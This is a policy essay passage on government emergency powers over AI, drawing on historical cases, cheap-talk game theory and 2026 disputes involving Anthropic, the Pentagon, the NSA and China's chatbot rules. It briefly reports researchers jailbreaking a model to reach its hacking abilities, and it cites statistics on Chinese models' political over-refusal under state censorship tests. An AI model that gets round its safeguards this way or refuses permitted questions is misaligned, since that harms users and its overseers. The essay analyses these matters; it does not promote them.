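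South Korea's parliament ended an attempted seizure of power within hours. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the assembly demands it, and 190 members got into the building and voted to demand it. The legal rule mattered, but it also depended on people being willing to climb fences and on soldiers not shooting them. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* credits swift public protest, the efforts of parliamentary staff and some hesitation among the security forces.

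Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in 1975, jailed opponents and had the constitution amended to limit the courts' power to review the emergency. Voters were able to remove her in 1977 only because she chose to call an election, which she apparently expected to win. The next government reversed the amendment.

Hungary is the clearest contrast. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how Viktor Orbán's government kept the country under successive emergencies from 2015, first over migration, then Covid-19 and then the war in Ukraine. The government repeatedly rewrote the constitutional rules on emergencies to weaken oversight, and often used its emergency powers for unrelated matters. The institute chose its five countries because democracy had declined in all of them, so they can't show how common such abuse is. But Hungary does show how a government can keep emergency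 powers by replacing each emergency with another when it ends.

In the successful cases, someone outside the executive could end the power and was free to try. It also helped when the danger had clearly passed. Britain detained people without trial during the Second World War and revoked the regulation as soon as the war in Europe ended. Its wartime identity cards had no such clear end point, because officials kept finding them useful. Police were still demanding them in 1950, when a driver, Clarence Willcock, refused to show his. The judges at his appeal criticised the practice, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

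Powers over AI are likely to resemble the identity cards, because the danger will have no end date and each new model could renew it. For emergencies of uncertain length, the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman has proposed what Bjørnskov and Voigt describe as a "supermajoritarian escalator", a rule that requires a larger parliamentary majority to extend an emergency the longer it lasts. Continuing a ban on large training runs might take a bare majority at first, then 60 per cent after a few months, and eventually 80 per cent. Parliament could keep extending the ban if nearly every party recognised the danger, but a president who relied on loyalists would soon lack the votes. The rule would also let a small minority end a ban that was still necessary, and someone who expects a single mistake to cause extinction may find that risk unacceptable.

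## Whether a government's stated intentions are enough to trust it

Voting rules like Bruce Ackerman's escalator matter even when a government says it wants a power only for safety. Most governments that say this probably mean it, and American officials gave assurances of this kind about AI in 2026. But a government planning to abuse the power would say the same thing, and sincere officials may come under new pressure or lose the next election. Detecting lies would therefore expose pretexts, but it would not prevent capture or keep a bad successor from misusing the power.

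### What costless talk can reveal

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and nobody can verify it. Such statements can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who doesn't. The employer has a demanding job for an able person and an easier one for someone less able. If Sally would hate whichever job didn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. But if the demanding job pays so much better that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim to be able, and the employer learns nothing.

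A government asking for emergency control of AI usually wants parliament to say yes, whether it plans to prevent a catastrophe or to jail its opponents. *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a similar example, in which Sally wants the better-paid job and her talk conveys nothing because she always wants the same response.

Interests often conflict only in part. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an expert can then pass on rough information but not exact information. Suppose an agency knows how dangerous a new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and parliament chooses how strict the controls should be. Parliament wants the strictness to equal the danger, while the agency wants it to be 0.1 higher. For each, the harm grows with the square of the distance from the strictness it wants. If the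 agency reported precise figures, it would add 0.1 to each. Parliament would learn to subtract 0.1, and the agency would start adding 0.2.

The agency can do better by saying only "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. Parliament responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3 the agency would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Below 0.3 it prefers the response to "low", and above 0.3 the response to "high", so it has no reason to lie. But if the agency wanted controls 0.25 stricter than parliament did, it would always say "high", and parliament would have to ignore it. An agency whose budget and powers grow with every alarm could easily want controls that much stricter.

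Promises about future conduct are even harder to believe. Farrell and Rabin suggest asking whether the speaker would want people to believe the promise only if it were true, and whether their belief would give the speaker a reason to keep it. "I'm going to the Italian restaurant" passes both tests when two friends want to eat together. A government's promise to use an AI system only against terrorists can fail both. A government that plans to use the system against journalists also wants people to believe the promise, and those who do will watch the government less closely, which makes the abuse easier.

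Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that people lie less than this reasoning implies. Lying can also have bad consequences for the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and, at the other, disclosures in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. A minister's evidence to a parliamentary inquiry falls somewhere in between, because a minister who misleads parliament may have to resign. That makes an assurance given to the inquiry more credible than the same assurance in a press release.

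### How far a promise should change an estimate

Suppose, purely for illustration, that out of 1,000 governments, 800 are benign and 200 would abuse a new power over AI. Ninety-nine per cent of the benign governments and 95 per cent of the would-be abusers say they have good intentions. Each can then accept or refuse a binding limit, such as an independent board that can veto any use of the AI system against people inside the country. Sixty per cent of the benign governments accept, as do 10 per cent of the would-be abusers.

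| What a government does | Benign | Would-be abusers | Chance that it is benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professes good intentions | 792 | 190 | 81% |
| Doesn't profess them | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Accepts the limit | 480 | 20 | 96% |
| Refuses the limit | 320 | 180 | 64% |

An observer who knew nothing else would start with 80 per cent confidence that a given government was benign. If the government says its intentions are good, that confidence rises only to 792/982, or about 81 per cent, because benign governments are hardly more likely than abusers to say so. Benign governments are six times as likely as abusers to accept the limit, so acceptance raises confidence to 480/500, or 96 per cent.

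Most of the governments that refuse the limit are still benign, and some may fear that a veto would slow them down in a crisis, so refusal doesn't prove bad intentions. Acceptance would be much less convincing evidence of good intentions if the limit were weak. If the president could dismiss the board at will, and 55 per cent of would-be abusers therefore accepted the limit, acceptance would raise confidence only to about 81 per cent, the same as a profession of good intentions. A strong limit may also stop the 20 abusers who accept it, perhaps expecting to get round it.

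### Why sincere intentions may not last

A ruler can try to build a reputation for keeping promises, or accept rules that make breaking them difficult. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, a study of seventeenth-century English public finance, North and Weingast (1989) write that history has very few examples of reputation working by itself, because rulers repeatedly ran short of money and eventually broke their promises.

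Reputation gives a ruler reason to keep his word when he cares enough about the future. Suppose a king could gain 100 by refusing to repay a loan, but his reputation is worth 10 a year to him, starting next year. If he values each year at 95 per cent of the one before, his reputation is worth 10 × 0.95/0.05, or 190, so he repays. If he is losing a war and may not keep his throne, he might value each year at only 80 per cent of the one before. His reputation is then worth 10 × 0.8/0.2, or 40, so he keeps the money.

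The Stuart kings often behaved this way. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent interest. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal, and made the lenders renew the loan. They received no interest for several years, and the Crown repaid them in 1628. James also offered to sell the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to limit the number, then sold more than he had promised. By 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

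A government might sincerely promise never to use its AI project for domestic surveillance, and keep the promise for four quiet years. Then separatists bomb a railway station, or the opposition looks certain to win an election after pledging to prosecute the ruling party's leaders. Those in power now have much more to gain by breaking the promise, even though their characters haven't changed.

The people in power may change too. In "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that anyone who wants to impose a single plan on a whole society needs a large and obedient following. Independent-minded people disagree too much to provide one, so the leader recruits the docile and unites them through hatred of an enemy. Once in power, the regime needs staff who will do cruel things. Decent people refuse, and being willing becomes a way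 to get promoted.

Hayek's argument was about totalitarian rule and doesn't apply to every large public programme. After 1945 the British government took over the coal mines, the railways and most hospitals, and Britain remained a democracy. His point about promotion is more useful for AI. An office that tests whether models help with pathogens will mostly attract biologists. If its leaders also tell it to search users' conversations for the names of journalists' sources, the employees who object may leave, and those who stay will choose the next recruits.

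Government jobs don't always attract the least honest people. In a 2017 study, the economists Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang paid Indian students according to the dice rolls they reported, and the students who seemed to cheat were more likely to want government work. Researchers in Denmark, where corruption is rare, ran a similar test and found that honest students were more attracted to public service. Who wants these jobs probably depends on what people expect to get away with in them.

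### The successor problem

Even a government that never abuses its powers must eventually hand them to another. Suppose that each election has a 10 per cent chance of producing a winner who would abuse a particular power. Over five elections, or roughly twenty years, the chance of at least one such winner is about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵).

| Chance of an abusive winner at each election | One election | Five elections | Ten elections |
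|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% |

The calculation assumes that elections are independent. But bad winners may come in clusters, which would make a run of good governments more likely but a bad period longer. The power might also raise the risk by making office more attractive to people who would misuse it. And an abusive winner can rig the next election, so the country may not get a chance to vote them out.

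Even someone who trusts the present government completely should care how long a power will last, because a later government could inherit it. The risk would be much smaller if the power lapsed after one election unless parliament voted to renew it. A later government could also keep the power and remove its safeguards. If rules against domestic surveillance existed only in an executive order, a new president could cancel them as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

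Sometimes a government's successor is a foreign power. In the 1930s Dutch officials built one of the most complete population registers in Europe for ordinary administration, and it recorded people's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used the register to find Jews, which its designers had not intended. About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians consider the register one of several reasons for the difference.

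### How England made promises believable

Parliament partly solved the problem of unreliable kings in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when it replaced James II with William and Mary and put new limits on the Crown. It confirmed that only Parliament could raise new taxes, gained a veto over spending, and soon won the right to audit the accounts. The king could no longer dismiss judges for ruling against him. North and Weingast regard these changes as a credible commitment, meaning a promise that its maker either can't break or would be worse off for breaking.

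The new rules lasted partly because the English had dethroned two kings in forty years, so the threat to remove another was believable. But William also gained from accepting them. Parliament agreed to provide enough tax revenue, so he had less reason to raise money illegally, and he was able to fight a major war against France.

Parliament also began to protect lenders by setting aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. From 1694 much of the government's borrowing went through the new Bank of England, which couldn't lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government stopped paying interest on its existing debt, the Bank would have to stop its own payments, and the government would find it hard to use the rest of the loan.

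Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 6 to 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. Limits on the king had apparently made the state much stronger, because people were willing to lend it more.

North and Weingast also ask why Parliament didn't behave as the king had, since its members' motives were no better. They answer that several institutions had to agree. Only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could approve it, while independent judges protected people's property from both. Proposals to put an AI project under a powerful board raise the same problem, because the board would itself need limits.

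The main historical objection is that lenders took much longer to trust the new system. *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and political instability. British rates moved with Dutch rates, which suggests that wider conditions affected both countries. Britain also paid at least as much interest as some European states that protected property less well. In an earlier paper, Sussman and Yafeh reported that the extra interest lenders demanded for risk had increased after the revolution. London's city government had briefly been able to borrow at about 4 per cent in 1680, before any of these reforms.

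This is strong evidence that lenders did not reward the reforms immediately, but weaker evidence that the reforms failed to restrain the Crown, because interest rates depend on many other things and the government did borrow unprecedented sums. A similar delay would be a problem for AI, because a government that accepted strict limits on its AI project might wait decades for its rivals to believe in them, and those rivals might keep racing in the meantime.

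### Rights that exist only on paper

Writing a limit into a constitution doesn't make it a credible commitment. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech and the press, and barred arrests without a court decision or a prosecutor's approval. Over the next two years, Stalin's secret police executed about 680,000 people.

The legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg measured how common such gaps are by comparing the rights in each country's constitution with the government's behaviour. I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of “sham constitutions”* (2012) explains that their scoring covered civil and political freedoms; social, economic and group rights; and protection from abuses such as torture. A country scored badly if its constitution promised many rights that its government ignored. Sudan scored worst, followed by Zimbabwe. Uganda wasn't among the worst 25, although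 a Ugandan law lecturer had just called its constitution "an elaborate farce".

Because the score measures broken promises, a repressive government does fairly well if it promises little. Albert (2013), in *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China*, reports that China's constitution was among the 25 worst sham constitutions in 1986, but by 2006 had left that list and was among the 25 weakest, which promise little and deliver little. A government that openly claimed the right to use AI against dissidents would be keeping its word if it did so, so honesty about intentions isn't enough either.

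Some constitutional rights do make a difference. Versteeg and a co-author later compared different kinds of rights and found, according to Summary, Judgment's *Three Trends in Constitutional Rights Protection*, that rights matter most when people exercise them through formal organisations. A trade union or a church has members, money and lawyers, and a strong interest in defending its own freedom. An individual whose messages an AI system has read may never find out, let alone sue. A ban on AI surveillance would therefore probably work better if press associations and opposition parties could demand records and go to court. The researchers add that a right can only slow down a government determined to violate it, and that such a government will usually succeed in the end.

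### Treaties and the states that break them

Governments also make promises to each other in treaties. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) studied 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics. Violations were common among countries that had ratified the treaties. After accounting for wealth, war, democracy and other influences, Hathaway often found that ratification was associated with worse behaviour than expected, but there were some signs that it was associated with better behaviour in full democracies.

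Hathaway's explanation resembles the cheap-talk argument. When nobody enforces a treaty, a government can ratify it without giving up much, and the praise it wins may reduce the pressure to change. But Hathaway warns that the treaties may not have caused the worse behaviour. Abusive governments might be keener to ratify, or outsiders might learn more about abuses in countries that ratify.

Hathaway's data on torture shows a pattern similar to the worked example about binding limits. Among countries that were at least moderately democratic, those with the best records on torture had joined the Convention against Torture 49 per cent of the time, and those with the worst records 51 per cent of the time. Joining was therefore almost no guide to a country's conduct. Under Article 21, an optional clause of the convention, a state agrees to let other states file complaints against it. The best performers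 had accepted this clause 42 per cent of the time and the worst only 2 per cent.

If these rates applied to the 800 benign governments and 200 would-be abusers, joining the convention would leave confidence in a government at about 79 per cent, while accepting Article 21 would raise it to about 99 per cent. Governments hardly ever use Article 21 to complain about each other, so even a small risk of outside scrutiny seems to deter states with something to hide.

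Later researchers were more hopeful about treaties. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons found that treaties helped most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, where citizens had a reason to use a treaty and some freedom to do so. In 2014, the political scientist Christopher Fariss pointed out that human rights monitors had become stricter, which made governments appear not to be improving. After correcting for this, Fariss found that countries that had ratified the torture convention behaved better.

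*Justice Lost* finds little sign that the laws reform the most repressive states, even many years after ratification. This fits Simmons's finding, because courts and campaigners in those states aren't free to use a treaty. The reassuring results come mostly from countries where people can hold their own government to its promise.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and was one of the three governments that kept the official copies. At about the same time, its leaders secretly began a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme. A supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran much of it, using vaccine and drug research as cover. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked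 on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

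Mistrust was a cause as well as dishonesty. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet scientists and officials assumed the Americans were lying and had a secret programme too. Without inspections, neither side could prove its innocence, and Soviet officials could tell themselves that they were only keeping up. Governments that promised each other not to build dangerous AI would face the same difficulty if they couldn't inspect each other's data centres.

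The Soviet Union kept a different promise while its biological programme was still running. Under a 1987 treaty with the United States on medium-range missiles, American inspectors watched it destroy more than 1,800 missiles by 1991. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because missiles are large and easy to count, while a factory can make vaccines one week and anthrax the next. AI is more like the factory, so inspectors would need access to the computers.

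### Promises that politicians usually keep

Democratic parties keep many of their election pledges, so it is possible to be too cynical about their promises. In 2017 Robert Thomson and colleagues published a study of more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in twelve countries. Parties that went on to govern alone usually carried out most of their pledges, at least in part, and in Britain they did so for more than 80 per cent. An earlier review by François Pétry and Benoît Collette found that parties kept an average of 67 per cent of their pledges across many studies.

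These results show that a promise can be evidence of what a government will do even when no court will enforce it. But the promises studied were made under unusually favourable conditions: parties publish their pledges, voters can see whether their pensions have gone up, and the opposition has every reason to point out a failure. A promise not to misuse a classified AI system has none of these advantages. The studies also count pledges without weighting them by importance. A government that kept 80 of its 100 pledges but broke its promise not to spy on the opposition would still score 80 per cent.

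Coalition governments kept fewer of their pledges than parties that governed alone, because partners had to compromise and could block each other. Dividing authority over AI would likewise make it harder for a good government to deliver a safety programme it had promised voters, though it would also make it harder for a government to break a promise of restraint.

### What to check instead

Suppose a government says its new AI project will never spy on citizens. Someone deciding whether to support the project could look at the arrangements the officials work under instead of trying to judge whether they are sincere.

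| What to check | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access | The project reports on itself | Independent auditors can inspect its records and computers without warning |
| Power to refuse | Advisers can object | A court, board or legislature can stop a particular use |
| Cost of breach | Bad publicity | Funding stops, and the officials responsible face prosecution |
| Past conduct | The leader seems decent | The institution has obeyed inconvenient limits under rival parties |
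| Ease of reversal | Ending the project needs the leader's consent | It ends unless the legislature renews it |

Outside access and the power to refuse are each much less useful without the other. Auditors who can't stop anything may have to watch an abuse continue while they write their report. A board that can refuse may still approve almost everything if it sees only what the project shows it. The secret court that allowed the National Security Agency to collect Americans' phone records had the power to refuse, but it heard arguments only from the government.

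The penalty for breaking a commitment has to be large compared with what an abuser could gain. A heavy fine might deter a manager who wants to cut corners on testing, but it wouldn't deter a president who expected to use the system to stay in power for life. To deter that kind of abuse, the penalty must fall on people whose help the president needs, such as engineers and police chiefs, and they must believe that someone will be able to impose it.

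Past conduct is most informative when the government had something to lose by behaving well. A government that published an embarrassing audit just before an election has given better evidence than one that has never faced a hard choice. But one leader's record is weak evidence about the next, so the institution's record under rival parties is more useful.

Ease of reversal matters most when the other protections fail, and it depends on more than the law. Parliament can quickly repeal a surveillance power, but it can't be sure of recovering every copy of the data collected under it. The Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's population register in March 1943 and destroyed only about 15 per cent of the records.

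## What governments have done in the name of AI safety and security

By December 2026 the US government had used its power over AI often enough for people to compare these worries with real events, and China had been regulating chatbots for more than three years. Five questions apply to each case: what danger officials named, whether it was real, who gained power, whether anyone could contest the decision, and whether the government reversed it.

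Whether officials cited AI safety or national security also matters. The two overlap when a model can break into computer networks, but an official can invoke national security while dismissing everything safety researchers believe. Such an official may be as eager for power as the rulers that critics of safety advocacy fear, without needing the safety movement's help.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

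American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon didn't treat those limits as a threat. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

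In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two of them. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the company's concerns understandable, and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to the country and the second that it was essential.

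Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan while working at the White House, said on the podcast EconTalk (2026) that the government normally reserves this designation for companies from hostile countries.

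Officials said the danger was sabotage. They set out their reasons in a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once it was running on military systems. In court the government retreated from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining reason was a lack of trust in Anthropic, which officials based on the company's criticism of them.

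A milder version of the worry is reasonable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the armed forces face uncertainty if a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. But Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and, by Ball's account, planned to rely on technical safeguards that would let its system recognise and refuse requests for mass surveillance. If officials mainly feared that a model would disobey them, OpenAI's plan should have worried them more than Anthropic's contract.

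Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its model.

The federal appeals court in Washington considered a 2018 supply-chain law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, saying it would not lightly override the Pentagon during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national-security work, Huamani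 (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words show that lawmakers had different threats in mind.

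The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work that contractors do for it, and Lin agreed that it could choose its own suppliers. Lin's ruling, which was still in effect after the appeal court's decision, protects Anthropic from the wider measures.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the September ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably rehear the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that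 favoured the executive.

So Anthropic could contest the decision, and it won back much of what it had lost. But Lin's ruling came six months after the ban, and the company had told the appeals court it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. A smaller developer might have given in long before August.

### Executive Order 14409

The next measure addressed a much less controversial danger. By spring 2026 the newest models, above all Anthropic's Claude Mythos, could find thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software faster than anyone could repair them. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

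Under the order, the government develops a classified set of tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. They may also work with the government to select those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

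Developers can't refuse the label, although they can refuse to share a model. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complaining that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives nobody a right to sue.

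The label carries no legal penalty, so this power is small so far, but customers and investors may treat the label as a warning, and a later government could attach duties to it. Helping to choose the trusted partners also gives the government influence, because a bank or power company that gets early access to a strong model can repair its systems before its competitors do.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. This safeguard stops officials from treating the order itself as authority for a licensing system, but it doesn't prevent them from using other laws, and another clause leaves agencies' existing powers intact.

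The order's history suggests that officials were not eager for this power. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days of access, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony in May because he thought it might slow American companies down. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, celebrated the cut to 30 days.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader move away from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns that major developers could decline to take part, that 30 days might not be enough to find the risks, and that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract spies.

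### Eighteen days offline

Ten days after the order, Anthropic switched off its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone. Mythos 5 was built for cybersecurity, and Fable 5 was a version with more safeguards for general use. Anthropic cut off all users because the government had told it to stop every foreign national from using the models, including those inside the United States and those who worked for the company, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

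The reason was that researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had jailbroken Fable 5, getting round its safeguards to reach the hacking abilities of the underlying Mythos model. Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China would exploit the jailbreak, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cautions that this explanation comes from anonymous sources. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and common to other companies' models.

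The government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that the most likely legal basis was a 2018 law on exports. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but had never issued an order this broad, under which a foreign engineer in California needed a government licence to use a chatbot.

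This was effectively a licensing requirement, imposed days after Trump had disavowed any such system. The 2018 law exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review, so Amodei and his colleagues had to argue their case in meetings with officials.

In late June the government began to relent, letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. According to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity it noticed, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. The company also promised to let federal authorities test new frontier models before release.

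The controls ended after eighteen days, but the company's promises had no announced end date. This is a small example of the ratchet that Higgs described, in which a government keeps part of what it gained in a crisis. The promises may well be good for safety, since many researchers recommend testing before release. But the company made them while its main products were offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove notes that it would be selling those shares under the threat of another shutdown.

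### Promises, requests and a secret regulator

The voluntary system in Trump's order was due by 1 August. The government had not published the framework by the end of that month, so outsiders couldn't read the terms on which it would examine new models. On 29 September, AI developers signed voluntary commitments.

A company can usually withdraw from such commitments without breaking the law, but they are as hard to challenge in court as the informal requests Leicht describes. How voluntary they are depends on what officials could do to a company that refused. After the June shutdown, every developer knew the government could take a model offline without publishing a reason.

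In December, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (described in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had themselves warned the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all the companies had paused.

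On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies announced no pause. A few days later the NSA disputed the reports about its request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

There are good reasons to take the danger seriously. Encryption protects bank payments and private messages, and organisations need years to replace it. The NSA also warned the public and told companies how to upgrade, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to exploit the weaknesses. But the NSA isn't a neutral judge of who should study such flaws, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Snowden's leaks in 2013 suggested that it had deliberately weakened a public encryption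 standard.

VandeHei also claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. According to the article, the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The article names no official as the source, and it praises the government's handling of encryption as "smart, proactive thinking". If the claim is right, though, officials have much of the power of a licensing agency without published grounds, deadlines or appeals. Leicht feared that giving the NSA a central role would lead to something close to this.

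### China's rules on generative AI

The American government mostly avoided the language of safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so China's rules don't separate the two.

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other agencies issued rules for generative AI services offered to the public. The rules ban material that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, and require developers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy. They also require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

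A technical standard published in 2024 explains how a developer can prepare for the assessment. It lists 31 risks, including bias, breaches of privacy and stolen trade secrets, but begins with political offences such as inciting subversion. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover the risks, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable.

The developer must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. To stop developers from passing by making models refuse every sensitive question, the standard requires another 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these.

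The effects are visible in how Chinese models handle political questions. In a study published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 such questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36 per cent and Baidu's refused 32 per cent, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate.

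Censored training data could explain some of this, because a model that learns from a censored internet will repeat its omissions. But the Chinese models also censored more when the researchers asked in English, which suggests that developers intervened deliberately. The study can't show how much of that intervention the 2023 rules caused, since Chinese companies had followed older censorship laws for decades.

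Companies and academics had some influence while the rules were in draft. The regulator softened a demand that everything a model generates be true, and exempted models that the public can't use. Once the rules were in force, developers had no independent court or free press to turn to.

China's chatbot rules are the clearest example of a government including political control in a safety test. A company must show in the same assessment that its chatbot won't help a fraudster and that it won't insult the state. But the rules are weak evidence that safety advocates give rulers a new excuse, because the Communist Party already censored newspapers and websites and didn't need warnings about AI catastrophe to extend that censorship to chatbots. They are better evidence that a safety assessment protects the public only from what the people who write it consider dangerous, since here those people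 answer to the ruling party.

### Public safety and surveillance

Governments also use AI to watch and classify people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six such systems to find which features make authoritarian practices easier. It draws on audits, purchasing records, official statements, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism. It traces each system through ten stages, from the original idea and its public justification through purchase, testing and launch to oversight and current use.

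They then looked for features that served six authoritarian practices: concentrating coercive power, weakening accountability, keeping safeguards only for show, controlling information, repressing people pre-emptively, and singling out particular groups.

| System | What it does | Justified by public safety or law enforcement? | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras, United States | Read number plates and let police search them | Yes | Still spreading |
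| Facial recognition vans, United Kingdom | Look for suspects among passers-by | Yes | Still spreading |
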